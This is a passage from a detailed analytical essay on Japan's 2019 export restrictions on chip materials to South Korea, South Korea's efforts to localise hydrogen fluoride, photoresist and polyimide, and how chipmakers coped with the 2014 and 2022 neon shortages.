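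The comparison would also overstate the fall in exports to South Korea if Japanese firms sold other countries the goods they could not sell to South Korea, because exports to those countries would rise. The economists therefore repeated the analysis without the United States, China, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and got much the same result.

The restrictions also affected only a few trade flows, which makes ordinary significance tests overconfident. Makioka and Zhang therefore compared South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride with a weighted mix of other imports that had tracked them before 2019, mostly Chinese hydrogen fluoride and related Japanese chemicals. Actual imports dropped far below this mix after July 2019. In their 2024 revision of the paper, they also ran 1,000 placebo tests that assumed the restrictions had hit some other product or country, and the real effect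 stood out from the placebo results. They estimate in the revision that imports fell 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019, which is consistent with the earlier figure, an average over almost two years.

METI's strictness explains only part of the fall in exports. Exports were still about 85 percent below the comparison in 2021, long after METI began granting licences for the liquid. By then, many South Korean buyers had other sources and no longer wanted as much. The drop in late 2019 may also have been slightly larger than estimated, because the logarithm leaves out months with no exports.

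### Did hydrogen fluoride go through the United States?

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States nearly doubled after July 2019, and South Korean imports of the chemical from the United States rose by 281.5 percent. Makioka and Zhang raised the possibility that some Japanese hydrogen fluoride reached South Korea through the United States, which would have weakened the restrictions without showing up in data on trade between Japan and South Korea.

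South Korea's purchases of hydrogen fluoride from the United States were too small to matter much. In 2018, it bought about $600,000 from the United States and $73 million from Japan. Even a tenfold rise in purchases from the United States would have replaced less than a tenth of the value that South Korea stopped buying from Japan. American fabs may also have bought more for their own use. The 2024 revision no longer lists the rise in exports to the United States among its main findings.

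### Did any chip production stop?

In October 2019, South Korea's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual harm to production from the restrictions, and Kim Sang-jo, the president's chief policy secretary, said he knew of no confirmed case of direct damage to the economy. Both statements come from South Korean press reports that CISTEC collected to argue that the WTO case was pointless. They are still strong evidence, because they undercut South Korea's own complaint, which proof of damage would have helped.

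Trade data give weak evidence that South Korea lost chip output. Its chip exports fell relative to other exports in the last quarter of 2019, in quantity rather than price. But demand for memory chips, the country's main chip product, was weak in the second half of 2019, and Makioka and Zhang warn against reading much into the result.

The economists also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97 percent in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that firms put off buying machines because the supply of chemicals to run them was uncertain. Weak demand for memory is at least as good an explanation, since chipmakers postpone expansion in a slump. Dutch machines also cost an average of $17 million each, so a few deliveries can swing the figures. If the restrictions played a part, they delayed new capacity without stopping existing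 lines. South Korea's exports of chipmaking machines to China rose several times over, and the economists suggest that the restrictions may have led Samsung and SK Hynix to move some production to their Chinese plants. China's drive to expand its chip industry could also account for much of the increase.

Large enough stocks could have kept the fabs running for five months with almost no Japanese liquid and no lost wafers. The rule from the hypothetical fab gives a rough idea of how much they would have needed. From 4 July to the start of December is about 21 weeks. If Japan had supplied 32 percent of what a fab needed and every other supplier kept delivering, the fab would have drawn about 7 weeks of normal use from stock. If Japan had supplied 70 percent, it would have drawn about 15 weeks.

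The restrictions also created uncertainty, which wafer counts don't measure. In July and August 2019, an index of uncertainty about South Korea's trade policy, which Makioka and Zhang cite, reached its highest level in two decades. Imports of Japanese photoresist spiked in July, probably because buyers were stocking up, even though most photoresist was not restricted.

### What Japanese suppliers lost

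Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers suffered the clearest losses. Their sales to South Korea fell by about 6 billion yen (about $55 million) a year, according to Asia Economy's summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. That drop equals about three-quarters of what South Korea spent on Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018.

Stella Chemifa, one of the main producers of hydrogen fluoride, shipped 26 percent less of it for chips and displays in the year to March 2020. Its accounts show the effect, starting with the earnings report for April to September 2019, *2020年3月期 第2四半期決算短信〔日本基準〕（連結）* (2019). The company publishes cumulative totals, so the figures for the two later quarters come from subtracting each report's totals from those in the next.

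| Period | Sales (yen) | Change on a year earlier | Operating profit (yen) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2019 | 17.1 billion | −11.9% | 996 million | −53.9% |
| October–December 2019 | 7.6 billion | −18.2% | 653 million | −10.3% |
| January–March 2020 | 9.0 billion | −6.8% | 758 million | +19.2% |
| Year to March 2021 | 32.9 billion | −2.5% | 4.1 billion | +69.5% |

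METI's restrictions caused only part of the fall, because the first row includes three months before they began and the memory slump would have reduced Stella Chemifa's sales anyway. Profit recovered quickly and, in the year to March 2021, was higher than before the dispute, but sales were still 14 percent lower and much of the lost business had not returned.

Makioka and Zhang looked at the accounts of four other Japanese producers of related chemicals, including Morita Chemical. Their sales in Japan fell each year from 2019 to 2021, by 2.6, 2.3 and 10.3 percent, while their subsidiaries in South Korea grew. This is weak evidence because it covers only four companies during a pandemic, and the economists call it only suggestive. Japan's total output of hydrofluoric acid did not decline after July 2019, so Japanese producers as a whole seem to have found other uses or buyers for it.

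### Why photoresist kept flowing

South Korea depended on Japan more heavily for photoresist than for hydrogen fluoride, yet the restrictions barely affected photoresist exports, largely because the order covered so little of it. According to EY's briefing, the order applied to resists for light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, along with a few types for electron beams and other special techniques. It left out the resists that most fabs used, which were for light of 193 nanometres and longer. The covered resists were mainly for EUV, which had only just entered production. Less than 1 percent of the photoresist category, by quantity, needed an individual licence.

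The share was larger by value because EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Japanese resist averaged $150 a kilogram in 2018. But the world market for EUV resist was still tiny.

METI could not simply have extended the restrictions to more materials, because its licensing powers apply mainly to goods on lists that governments agree on to limit the spread of weapons and military technology. It could change the type of licence required for a listed good, but ordinary photoresist was not listed, so METI would have needed a specific concern about military use to block it. Hydrogen fluoride was listed as an ingredient of chemical weapons, both pure and in any mixture containing more than 30 percent, and METI also examined it more strictly. A material's military uses therefore affected Japan's ability to delay exports more than South Korea's dependence on it did.

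METI restricted EUV resist less than its powers allowed. By 1 November it had granted three licences for EUV resist after reviews of 30 to 40 days, while the two for hydrogen fluoride gas took 50 to 90 days. Applications for polyimide did not arrive until mid-September, and METI approved them in about 15 days. Japan had reason for restraint because its suppliers feared that a long interruption would weaken their hold on the market. Kwon likewise interpreted the approval for Morita in December as an attempt to discourage South Korea from making its own materials.

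Samsung began buying EUV resist from a company in Belgium that the Japanese resist maker JSR owns jointly with the Belgian research institute IMEC. South Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium rose more than tenfold by value in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests a switch from cheap grades to EUV resist. METI's order applied only to goods leaving Japan, so it did not cover shipments from Belgium.

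## How far did South Korea replace Japanese materials?

In July 2021, two years into the restrictions, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, said the country had "achieved self-reliance in materials, parts, and equipment". A year later, according to Jeong's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that localisation had stagnated and imports from Japan were growing again. Localisation means moving production of an input into the buyer's own country, whether domestic or foreign-owned firms run the plants. Moon's claim was nearly right for hydrogen fluoride, while Nikkei's finding was nearly right for photoresist.

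### Hydrogen fluoride

In August 2019, Soulbrain, a South Korean company that already sold hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and SK Hynix, was building a plant to match the purity of the Japanese product, the Taipei Times reported. Samsung invested in the project, and Soulbrain finished the plant in early 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Semiconductor Industry Breathes Easier as Japan Lifts Export Restrictions*. In January 2020 it began making the liquid in volume at a purity of twelve nines (99.9999999999%). In a paper on the effects of the restrictions, the Mizuho analyst 村重 notes that Japan's Stella Chemifa also lists a purity of twelve nines or more for its own product.

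Soulbrain knew the chemistry, had the customers and had already started on the plant, so South Korea had a domestic source about six months after Japan acted. Until then, chipmakers relied on stocks and extra imports from Taiwan, China and the United States. By late 2022 Samsung was using Soulbrain's liquid, ETNews reported, and three other South Korean firms had developed hydrogen fluoride as well.

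South Korea has made less progress in replacing Japanese hydrogen fluoride gas. In June 2020 SK Materials opened a 15-ton facility in Yeongju that produced the gas at 99.999% purity, according to Aju Daily. *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025), published by the small trade site SemiMedia, reports that Japanese firms still dominated supply of the gas, which the most advanced chips need. It gives no market share for the gas, so the size of the gap is unclear.

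Nobody had done this before 2019. Samsung and SK Hynix must have known the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake in Japan disrupted their supplies, 村重 argues. But importing was the most efficient option, and Japanese producers did not want to manufacture in South Korea because they feared losing their technology. Chipmakers also had to stop a running production line to test a substitute, which made little sense while the Japanese product kept arriving. The restrictions made those tests worthwhile.

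Chipmakers avoid changing a material once it is in their recipe, so few had reason to return to Japanese suppliers when Tokyo restored bulk licences in 2023. Morita Chemical used to send more than 90 percent of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea. A company official expected those sales never to recover fully and wanted to find buyers in the United States instead, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*.

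The rebound Nikkei reported was real but small. *Only Brief Success in Self-Reliance of Materials, Parts, and Equipment*, by Park, Jung and Moon, puts Japanese sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea at about $67 million in 2018, $36 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2020. Sales grew 33.5 percent in 2021, to $12.5 million, and were still growing in early 2022, when Nikkei wrote its article, but the 2022 total was only $8.3 million.

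South Korea also bought less hydrogen fluoride from other countries. SemiMedia reports that imports fell from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024. The 2018 figure must cover all countries, since Japan's sales were less than half of it. If chipmakers had switched to other foreign suppliers, total imports would have stayed about the same. The drop is the best evidence that domestic plants took over, though some of their output is partly Japanese. In 2021, joint ventures between Japanese and South Korean firms were doing the final processing of hydrofluoric acid, the liquid form, in South Korea.

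### Photoresist

Dongjin Semichem made South Korea's first chip photoresist in 1989 and later developed resists for successive generations of DUV light, its president recalls in the ETNews column *수출 1조달러, 반도체와 소재·부품·장비가 함께 쓴 기록* (2026). Even with that experience, the company took more than three years after the restrictions began to get an EUV resist into production. Samsung began using the resist in mass production for a single layer in late 2022, less than a year after it passed Samsung's reliability tests, according to ETNews' *Application of process on the 1 of semiconductor mass production lines*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had estimated two years for a new resist, which was, if anything, too short for a newcomer that also had to qualify its product.

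One layer is a small part of Samsung's demand. Digital Today reports an industry view that South Korean EUV resists are still aimed at general-purpose EUV work, and that chipmakers using the newest machines, which collect light over a wider angle, would struggle to get good yields without Japanese materials.

The American company DuPont has made little visible difference to the EUV resist market, though it once looked like a quicker route to replacing Japanese supply. In January 2020 it announced that it would develop and produce EUV resist in South Korea, and Nikkei warned that more such moves could hurt Japanese firms, as Kwon reported at the time. Japanese companies made all of the world's EUV resist sales in both 2019 and 2021, according to 村重. In 2025 SemiMedia put the combined share of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu at 97 percent, which leaves at most 3 percent for DuPont, Dongjin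 and everyone else.

Resists for older processes are easier to replace, and South Korean firms have made more progress with them. But SK Hynix was still buying most of its resist from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025). TrendForce, summarising a ZDNet report, attributes this to the 20 to 30 years of data and customer trust that Japanese firms have built up. Even after a South Korean firm has developed a substitute, qualifying it can take years.

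### Polyimide

Fluorinated polyimide is a screen material that matters little for AI chips, but it shows another way to reduce dependence. Kolon Industries began mass production right after the restrictions, according to Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. ("SoBuJang" is Korean shorthand for materials, parts and equipment.) Developing a film and building a production line for it takes more than a few weeks, so Kolon must have done most of the work before July 2019. In 2023, its film still could not fully replace the Japanese product.

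Samsung reduced its need for fluorinated polyimide by covering its folding phones with ultra-thin glass instead. By December 2022, ETNews considered demand for the material close to meaningless.

Trade figures don't settle whether South Korea replaced Japanese polyimide. One series shows Japan's share of polyimide imports falling from 42.9 percent in 2019 to 33.3 percent in 2022. Another, in Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*, puts the share at 93.0 percent in the year before the restrictions and 94.2 percent two years later. The two series probably use different customs codes, and the higher one is likely closer to the specialised grades that Japan restricted. If so, South Korea still bought nearly all its imported film from Japan, and using glass instead of film did more than Kolon's production to make that dependence harmless.

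### How a share can fall while the bill rises

Both sides of the argument quote shares published by South Korea's trade association. The 2018 figures below for hydrogen fluoride and polyimide are calculated from changes reported by Asia Economy, which seems to have swapped the two changes. Swapping them back gives 41.9 percent for hydrogen fluoride, in line with other reports of more than 40 percent.

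| Japan's share of South Korean imports, by value | Photoresist | Hydrogen fluoride | Polyimide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 93.2% | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| 2019 | 88.3% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| 2022 | 77.4% | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| 2023 | n.a. | Above 20% | n.a. |
| 2024 | 65.4% | n.a. | n.a. |

Makioka and Zhang report 88 percent for resist and 32 percent for hydrogen fluoride in 2018, the same figures this table has for 2019. One of the two series may be labeled with the wrong year, or they may count goods differently. The 2023 rise for hydrogen fluoride is based on data from the Japanese newspaper Asahi, and it is smaller than it looks because total imports were shrinking. Even 20 percent of the 2024 total would be $12 million.

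Photoresist is the puzzling one. Japan's share fell, yet Japan sold South Korea $328 million of it in 2020, more than before the restrictions, and $367 million in 2021. The arithmetic is simple:

V = s × M

South Korea can pay Japan more for resist even as Japan's share of its resist imports falls, provided total imports grow enough. A fall in that share from 93.2 to 77.4 percent leaves it at 0.83 of its old level, so Japan's sales hold steady if total imports grow by about 20 percent and rise if they grow by more.

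In the first year after the restrictions, South Korea bought a smaller share of its resist from Japan but spent more on Japanese resist. Its total resist imports rose from $311 million in the twelve months to June 2019 to $354 million in the next twelve, while Japan's share fell from 92.9 to 86.8 percent, according to a National Assembly Budget Office review that the journalist Moon summarised in *The Road Ahead Still Long for So-Bu-Jang*. By these figures, Japanese sales rose from about $289 million to $307 million, and other countries' sales more than doubled, from $22 million to $47 million. The quantity imported hardly changed, from 1,018 to 1,030 tons, so most of the increase in spending came from a higher average price.

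The same point may help explain a contradiction in the latest figures. SemiMedia puts Japan's share at 65.4 percent in 2024, while Tsai and Li's *JSR sets up EUV photoresist plant in South Korea* puts it at about 95 percent. Tsai and Li use customs data in tons, so they may be measuring weight where SemiMedia measures value. For both figures to be true, resist from other countries would have to cost about ten times as much per kilogram as Japan's. EUV resist costs that much, at $3,500 or more a kilogram, compared with an average of about $330 for the Japanese resist that South Korea imported in 2020.

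Much of the share Japan lost may have gone to JSR's joint venture in Belgium, which supplied a few dozen tons of EUV resist. JSR is Japanese, so a Japanese firm still earned part of the money. South Korea's trade ministry credited Belgian imports with helping to bring Japan's share of EUV resist below half by early 2022.

South Korea's resist imports from Japan fell from 992.6 tons in 2020 to 668.7 in 2023, and were running at a similar rate in 2024. South Korean resists probably replaced some of these imports, though weaker demand for chips in 2023 and production at Japanese plants in South Korea would also have reduced them.

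### What the state paid for

Seoul spent heavily on much more than three chemicals, including products such as car sensors. Its budget for materials, parts and equipment rose from 1.09 trillion won in 2019 to 2.55 trillion in 2021, when 86 percent of it went to research, according to Kwon and Kim's *Core Component Supply Stabilized but 2 Trillion Won Needed*. The trade ministry's research programme alone cost 4.7 trillion won (about US$3.4 billion) from 2020 to 2024.

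Some of the most useful help was administrative. One unnamed maker of hydrogen fluoride quickly got permission to expand its factory and let staff work longer hours, according to the ministry's own account from January 2021, relayed in Kwon's *Progress in Core Materials, Parts, and Equipment 'Localization'*. The ministry also said average stocks of the most important Japanese imports had more than doubled, which would have carried the hypothetical fab through its 40-week disruption.

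The state also paid for testing, the step that had held substitutes back before 2019. Small suppliers can't check a chemical's effect on yield without a working fab, and universities and public laboratories can't do it for them. In 2020, 74 large buyers and other manufacturers opened their production lines for trials, more than six times as many as the year before. By January 2021, the government had put 26.2 billion won into 262 such projects. The 113 companies that passed had sold 19.6 billion won of products, which was less than the trials cost, but sales had only just begun.

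Nikkei reported that Samsung and SK Hynix gave capital and technology to firms that could replace Japanese suppliers, as Samsung did with Soulbrain. Samsung spent 20.2 trillion won on research in 2019, about eight times the government's 2021 budget for materials, parts and equipment. Critics whom Kwon and Kim interviewed therefore wanted the state to rely more on tax relief for private investment and less on picking projects. One small firm twice failed to win state research money for a new silver alloy because it could not explain theoretically why the alloy worked.

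Evaluations of the spending have been thin. Shortly after the restrictions, the government put 248.5 billion won into three research schemes, and it later credited them with an economic effect of 600 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *SobuJang Supplementary Budget R&D Project Generates 600 Billion Won Economic Effect*. That total appears to combine 215.1 billion won in sales with 382.6 billion won in investment by the companies. But investment is a cost to the companies, and some of them would have invested anyway.

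The Budget Office's review of September 2020 was less favourable. It found that 93.4 percent of the sector's research projects between 2013 and 2018 met their technical goals, but only 49.8 percent led to a commercial product. There was no obvious improvement afterwards. Asia Economy's *4.7 Trillion Won Invested in Materials, Parts, and Equipment R&D* reported that patents registered by materials companies in the programme fell from 353 in 2020 to 249 in 2024, and that their sales from supported research also fell. The ministry had not analysed the causes, but blamed a weak chip market and the conflict between the United States and China in general terms.

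None of these figures compares supported companies with similar ones that got nothing. Japan's share of South Korea's imports of materials and components was also falling long before the programme, from 28.0 percent in 2003 to 17.8 percent in 2016 and 16.0 percent in 2020. The trend after 2019 looks much like the trend before it, except for hydrogen fluoride, where the restrictions themselves and Samsung's money probably mattered as much as public research grants.

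South Korea has also replaced some Japanese materials with imports from other countries. South Korean chipmakers relied more on Chinese raw materials in 2023 than in 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Korean chipmakers' reliance on Chinese raw materials deepens* (2024). Industry officials worried about this but pointed out that Chinese materials were cheap. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, estimated in 2023 that avoiding Japan had meant paying 110 or 120 won for materials that would otherwise have cost 100.

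### Japanese plants in South Korea

Much of the newest resist capacity in South Korea belongs to Japanese companies. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo signed a deal for a 101 billion won (US$73.1 million) resist plant in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, on 18 April 2023, less than a month after Japan restored bulk licences. It held the completion ceremony on 15 September 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). The company had been making EUV resist in the country since 2021.

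JSR broke ground in November 2024 on a South Korean plant for metal-oxide resist, a newer type of EUV resist, and plans to start production by the end of 2026. The trade ministry promised support. A joint venture between Japan's Tokuyama and South Korea's Lotte Chemical is also building a plant in Pyeongtaek to make the developer that washes away exposed resist. It is due to open in September 2027 (Bailey, *Tokuyama-LOTTE JV breaks ground on new tetramethylammonium hydroxide plant*).

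All of this counts as localisation, and it lowers Japan's share in the import statistics just as a South Korean plant would. It may not reduce Tokyo's leverage as much.

Making resist in Pyeongtaek mostly protects South Korea from Japanese export controls on goods already in production. METI's licences would not apply to resist shipped from there to a Samsung fab, just as they did not apply to JSR's shipments from Belgium in 2019. Seoul also has physical jurisdiction over the plant, which is half of Farrell and Newman's test for controlling a hub.

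If a local plant raised the share that other suppliers cover from 40 to 80 percent, the hypothetical fab would lose no production in a 40-week disruption. In a two-year disruption, it would lose about 9 weeks of production instead of about 50.

The Japanese government would still have some control over the plant's future. The 2019 order covered the technology for manufacturing the three materials as well as the materials themselves, as 村重 records in a footnote. METI could in principle require a company to get a licence each time it sent a new recipe to its South Korean subsidiary. Each new generation of chips tends to need new resists, so a plant cut off from its parent's laboratories would gradually fall behind, even as it continued to supply its existing products.

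Resist production in South Korea could also depend on Japan for ingredients. The Japanese chemical company Adeka plans to make metal compounds for metal-oxide resists in Ibaraki, north of Tokyo, from 2028, according to TrendForce. If plants in South Korea come to depend on such compounds, METI could restrict them instead of the finished resist, provided its export lists covered them. Stocks of ingredients would reduce the disruption, and a chemical company in another country might learn to make them, but development and qualification would have to start again.

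Japanese firms have good commercial reasons to keep building abroad. 村重 thinks the hydrogen fluoride makers could have limited their losses by opening or expanding plants in South Korea before 2019, and recommends that other materials companies consider doing so. Chiang reports in *Tokyo Ohka ramps up South Korea investment for advanced chip materials* that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans to speed up its South Korean investment to supply makers of AI chips. Each such plant protects a Japanese company's sales from Japan's export policy, but also reduces the supply that the Japanese government can withhold.

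## How did chipmakers get through the neon shortages?

Neon ran short in 2014 and again in 2022, both times mainly because production in Ukraine fell. At the start of 2022, Ukrainian firms supplied about half of the neon that chipmakers used, yet no large chipmaker seems to have stopped a fab in either shortage because it lacked neon. War and the steel business caused most of the lost supply, so the two cases are better evidence of how buyers cope without a supplier than of how a government bargains with its control of supply. Russia did restrict neon exports in 2022, but with little visible effect.

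### From steelworks to laser

Inside a DUV laser, an electric discharge joins argon and fluorine atoms into a molecule that breaks up almost at once and gives off 193-nanometre light. Neon makes up about 95 percent of the gas and takes no part in this reaction, but it is practically irreplaceable, according to the trade magazine R&D World. *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the laser performs much worse with helium, the obvious substitute. The laser does not use neon up, but the gas picks up impurities, so fabs have to replace it regularly.

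Neon makes up 0.0018 percent of air, so a plant must process at least about 55,000 cubic metres of air to get one cubic metre of neon. The oxygen plants at large steelworks already handle air on that scale. They separate it by cooling it until its main gases liquefy, each at a different temperature. The neon comes off with the nitrogen, in a crude mixture that also contains helium and is about half neon. A second plant, sometimes in another country, purifies the mixture to 99.999 percent neon or better.

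The Soviet Union fitted all its steelworks' oxygen plants with equipment to capture neon and other rare gases, and its research on laser weapons added to the capacity. Fukuda, of the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton, says that from 1990 to 2012 many of these plants released their crude neon into the air because nobody would buy it. Ukrainian firms learned to purify neon to the grade that chip lasers need, and they bought crude neon from both Russian and Ukrainian steelworks. Other countries had large steelworks too, but little reason to compete for such a small market. The US market for these laser gases is worth only about $40 million a year, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, a US International Trade Commission briefing (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022).

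### The first shortage

The first shortage began in July 2014, according to *Edelgase* (Elsner 2018), a study for Germany's raw materials agency. Most accounts blame Russia's annexation of Crimea that March, but the timing fits poorly, and the study gives several causes. Chip lasers had needed much more neon since 2012, while production in Eastern Europe was falling as steelworks closed old oxygen plants or replaced them with ones that didn't capture neon. At the end of 2014 Iceblick, the dominant Ukrainian purifier, changed owners, and its new president tried to impose extreme prices. Chipmakers panicked, bought straight from the purification plants and outbid one another.

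Ukraine's export statistics support the later date. Its rare gas exports averaged $52 a cubic metre in 2013, $51 in 2014 and $174 in 2015. These figures include krypton and xenon, and long contracts may have delayed the rise. But neon prices reportedly rose more than 600 percent after the annexation, and an increase that large would probably have shown up in the 2014 average if it had lasted. Fukuda reports that the price of a 6,000-litre bottle of neon rose from about $1,000 in 2014 to about $6,000 in late 2015, when world production of 400 million litres was about 75 million short of demand.

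Laser makers reduced how much gas their machines needed. Gigaphoton offered customers software that cut neon use by 25 percent on most of its lasers and by up to 50 percent on its most advanced DUV models. It also planned a system to recycle up to half of the gas and a programme to qualify a new gas supplier in as little as one month instead of six to twelve. These are best-case figures, because Fukuda was promoting the company's own products. Elsner's figures for the industry are similar, with savings of 25 to 70 percent.

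Semiconductor Digest's *Electronic gases market undergoing major shifts* put the wait for new capacity at two years, but producers also increased supply sooner from existing plants. Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese plants that already had capture equipment raised their output, and some idle ones restarted. World production rose by more than 40 percent in the year to mid-2016 and overtook demand. By 2017 the average price of Ukraine's rare gas exports had fallen back to $67.

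Some buyers remained better protected against shortages. Ukraine's share of the neon sold to chipmakers fell from about 70 percent in 2014 to about half by 2022, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines, bought only about 20 percent of its neon from Russia and Ukraine. American chipmakers changed much less and still imported nearly all their chip-grade neon from Ukraine in 2022. A South Korean attempt to produce neon at home using foreign technology had also ended by then. Neon had become cheap, so buyers had much less reason to keep paying for alternatives.

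### How much did Ukraine supply in 2022?

Neon was already scarce when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. China had closed steel mills from September 2021 to reduce pollution before the Winter Olympics, and neon prices had reportedly tripled. Cryoin, a neon producer in Odesa, stopped work on the day of the invasion to protect its staff. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russian forces soon besieged, and it also stopped, as did a smaller producer in Kyiv. The war also shut the Mariupol steelworks that produced crude neon, while Russian steelworks reportedly released their crude neon into the air because they had nowhere to store it.

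The Reuters report *Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (Alper, 2022) put the lost share at 45 to 54 percent. Other estimates, including one in the optics society SPIE's article *Noble gases and the shock of war*, range from 10 to 90 percent, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 45–54% | Ingas and Cryoin's share of the world's chip-grade neon, early 2022 | Alper |
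| About 50% | Ukraine's share of all neon, 2022 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| 50–70% | Ukraine's share of all neon before the invasion | SPIE |
| About 70% | Ukraine's share of neon sold to chipmakers, 2014 | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| Up to 90% | Ukraine's share of US neon imports over the previous decade | DeCarlo and Goodman |
| About 10% | Ukraine's share of all crude rare gases, 2022 | JRC |

The date mostly explains the 70 percent figure, since Ukraine lost market share after 2014. The 90 percent figure is for one importing country. The lowest figure covers crude gas, including krypton and xenon, which suggests that Ukraine was stronger in purifying gas than in producing it.

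Reuters' figure of about half is reasonable for 2022, judging by the producers' own numbers. The market-research firm Techcet estimated that chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, or roughly 600,000 cubic metres. Ingas made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month and sold about three-quarters of it to the chip industry, while Cryoin made 10,000 to 15,000. If all of Cryoin's output went to chips, the two firms supplied 255,000 to 360,000 cubic metres a year, or 43 to 60 percent of what chipmakers used. These production figures come from what the two companies told a reporter during the war.

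### Why the fabs kept running

South Korea was less exposed than the world as a whole. In 2021 it bought 60 percent of its imported neon from China, 23 percent from Ukraine and 5 percent from Russia. More than half had come from Ukraine as recently as 2020, according to Fadanelli (2022) in *Beyond the Data*, so South Korean buyers had shifted toward Chinese suppliers before the invasion.

South Korea's chipmakers also had stocks. Park's *3 Months of South Korea Semiconductor Raw Material Inventory* reported on 2 March 2022 that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough to last about three months. The industry minister said companies had raised their stocks of rare gases to three or four times the usual level, according to Kim's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*. Industry officials credited the lessons of 2014 and of Japan's 2019 restrictions. Fadanelli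 estimated that the reserves would last only two months. Press estimates of chipmakers' stocks worldwide ranged from one to twelve months.

By the rule from the hypothetical fab, a 13-week stock would last about 46 weeks at a fab that lost 28 percent of its neon, the combined share of Ukraine and Russia. The fab would draw only the missing 28 percent from stock, provided its other suppliers kept delivering. A fab that got 90 percent of its neon from Ukraine would run out after 14 weeks, in early June. American fabs must have found new suppliers or cut their use by then, but there is little public evidence of how they did it because gas companies sell mostly under confidential contracts. Techcet's president, Lita Shon-Roy, warned that many smaller chipmakers had no such stocks.

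Chinese producers filled much of the gap. One told Park in March that inquiries from abroad had risen five- or sixfold and that its output was nearing its limit. In May South Korea imported a record 17.1 tonnes of Chinese neon, ETNews reported. Production figures from POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, imply that the country's chipmakers then used about 10 tonnes a month, so the Chinese imports would have lasted them more than a month and a half. Buyers were probably rebuilding their stocks. They paid about $2.5 million a tonne, or around $42 million in total, more than twice what South Korea spent on all its neon imports in 2023.

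Chipmakers could afford these prices. Even if they had bought all 540 tonnes of the neon they used in 2021 at the highest South Korean import price, $2.9 million a tonne, the bill would have been about $1.6 billion, compared with world chip sales of $556 billion that year. Fixed-price contracts also protected them for a while. In August 2022 an official at a speciality gas company told ETNews that chipmakers were still paying first-quarter prices, although import prices had since risen more than sixfold.

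Lower gas use also helped, mostly through savings that laser makers had found years earlier. SPIE's 2023 article gives the same range of savings, 25 to 70 percent, that Elsner published in 2018, so it probably describes the response to the first shortage. Because of these savings, fabs needed less neon in 2022 but had less room to reduce their use further.

Chipmakers were also lucky that chip demand weakened sharply in the second half of 2022, which reduced demand for neon. In February 2023 South Korea imported only 2.4 tonnes, the least since October 2014 and about a week's use at the earlier rate. Stocks and Chinese supply had already got the fabs through the worst months, but the shortage might have lasted longer if chip demand had been booming.

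### POSCO, TEMC and SK Hynix

POSCO and TEMC, a small speciality gas company, shipped their first neon on 12 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. POSCO captured the crude gas at its Gwangyang steelworks, and TEMC purified it and mixed the finished laser gas. The plant could make about 22,000 cubic metres a year, or 16 percent of South Korean demand, according to Heo's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas*. POSCO repaid TEMC's initial investment and gave it long-term rights to buy the neon, which protected TEMC from much of the risk that prices would fall again.

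SK hynix tested the neon and began using it in production in April 2022. By October it got 40 percent of its neon from this source, and it aimed for 100 percent by 2024.

South Korea took about 28 months to get domestic neon into a fab. POSCO and TEMC started work at the end of 2019, a few months after Japan's restrictions, and a fab began using their neon less than two months after the invasion. That neon covered only a sixth of the country's needs, even though the companies used a steelworks that already had large oxygen plants. Three months of stocks would not have covered such a long lead time without Chinese neon. South Korea's experience fits JRC's estimate of one to three years to add capacity, plus several months to qualify a new source.

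SK Hynix almost certainly missed its 2024 target. If the plant's whole output met 40 percent of the company's needs, SK Hynix needed about 55,000 cubic metres of neon a year, two and a half times what the plant could make. In April 2024 the company still said it relied on imported neon. South Korea imported about 103 tonnes in 2023, roughly five-sixths of the annual demand implied by POSCO's figures, which leaves little room for domestic neon beyond the first plant's output. In November 2024, Asia Business Daily's *POSCO Jungtai Launches Localization of High-Purity Rare Gases* described POSCO as the country's only producer of crude rare gases.

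POSCO's second plant, also in Gwangyang, was due to open in November 2025 but opened in June 2026. It can purify 130,000 cubic metres of neon, krypton and xenon a year, about 52 percent of South Korean chipmakers' combined use of the three gases. When it announced the plant, POSCO (2026) described these gases as previously "entirely import-dependent", although it had celebrated complete localisation of neon in 2022. The first plant probably produced too little to make much difference to South Korea's dependence on imports.

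### Recycling

South Korean chipmakers developed large-scale neon recycling only after the worst of the shortage. In April 2024, SK Hynix and TEMC announced a system that collects used laser gas in a tank, then separates and purifies the neon. It recovered 72.7 percent of the neon, so a fab using it would need to buy only 27.3 percent of the neon its lasers consume. SK Hynix planned to raise the recovery rate to 77 percent.

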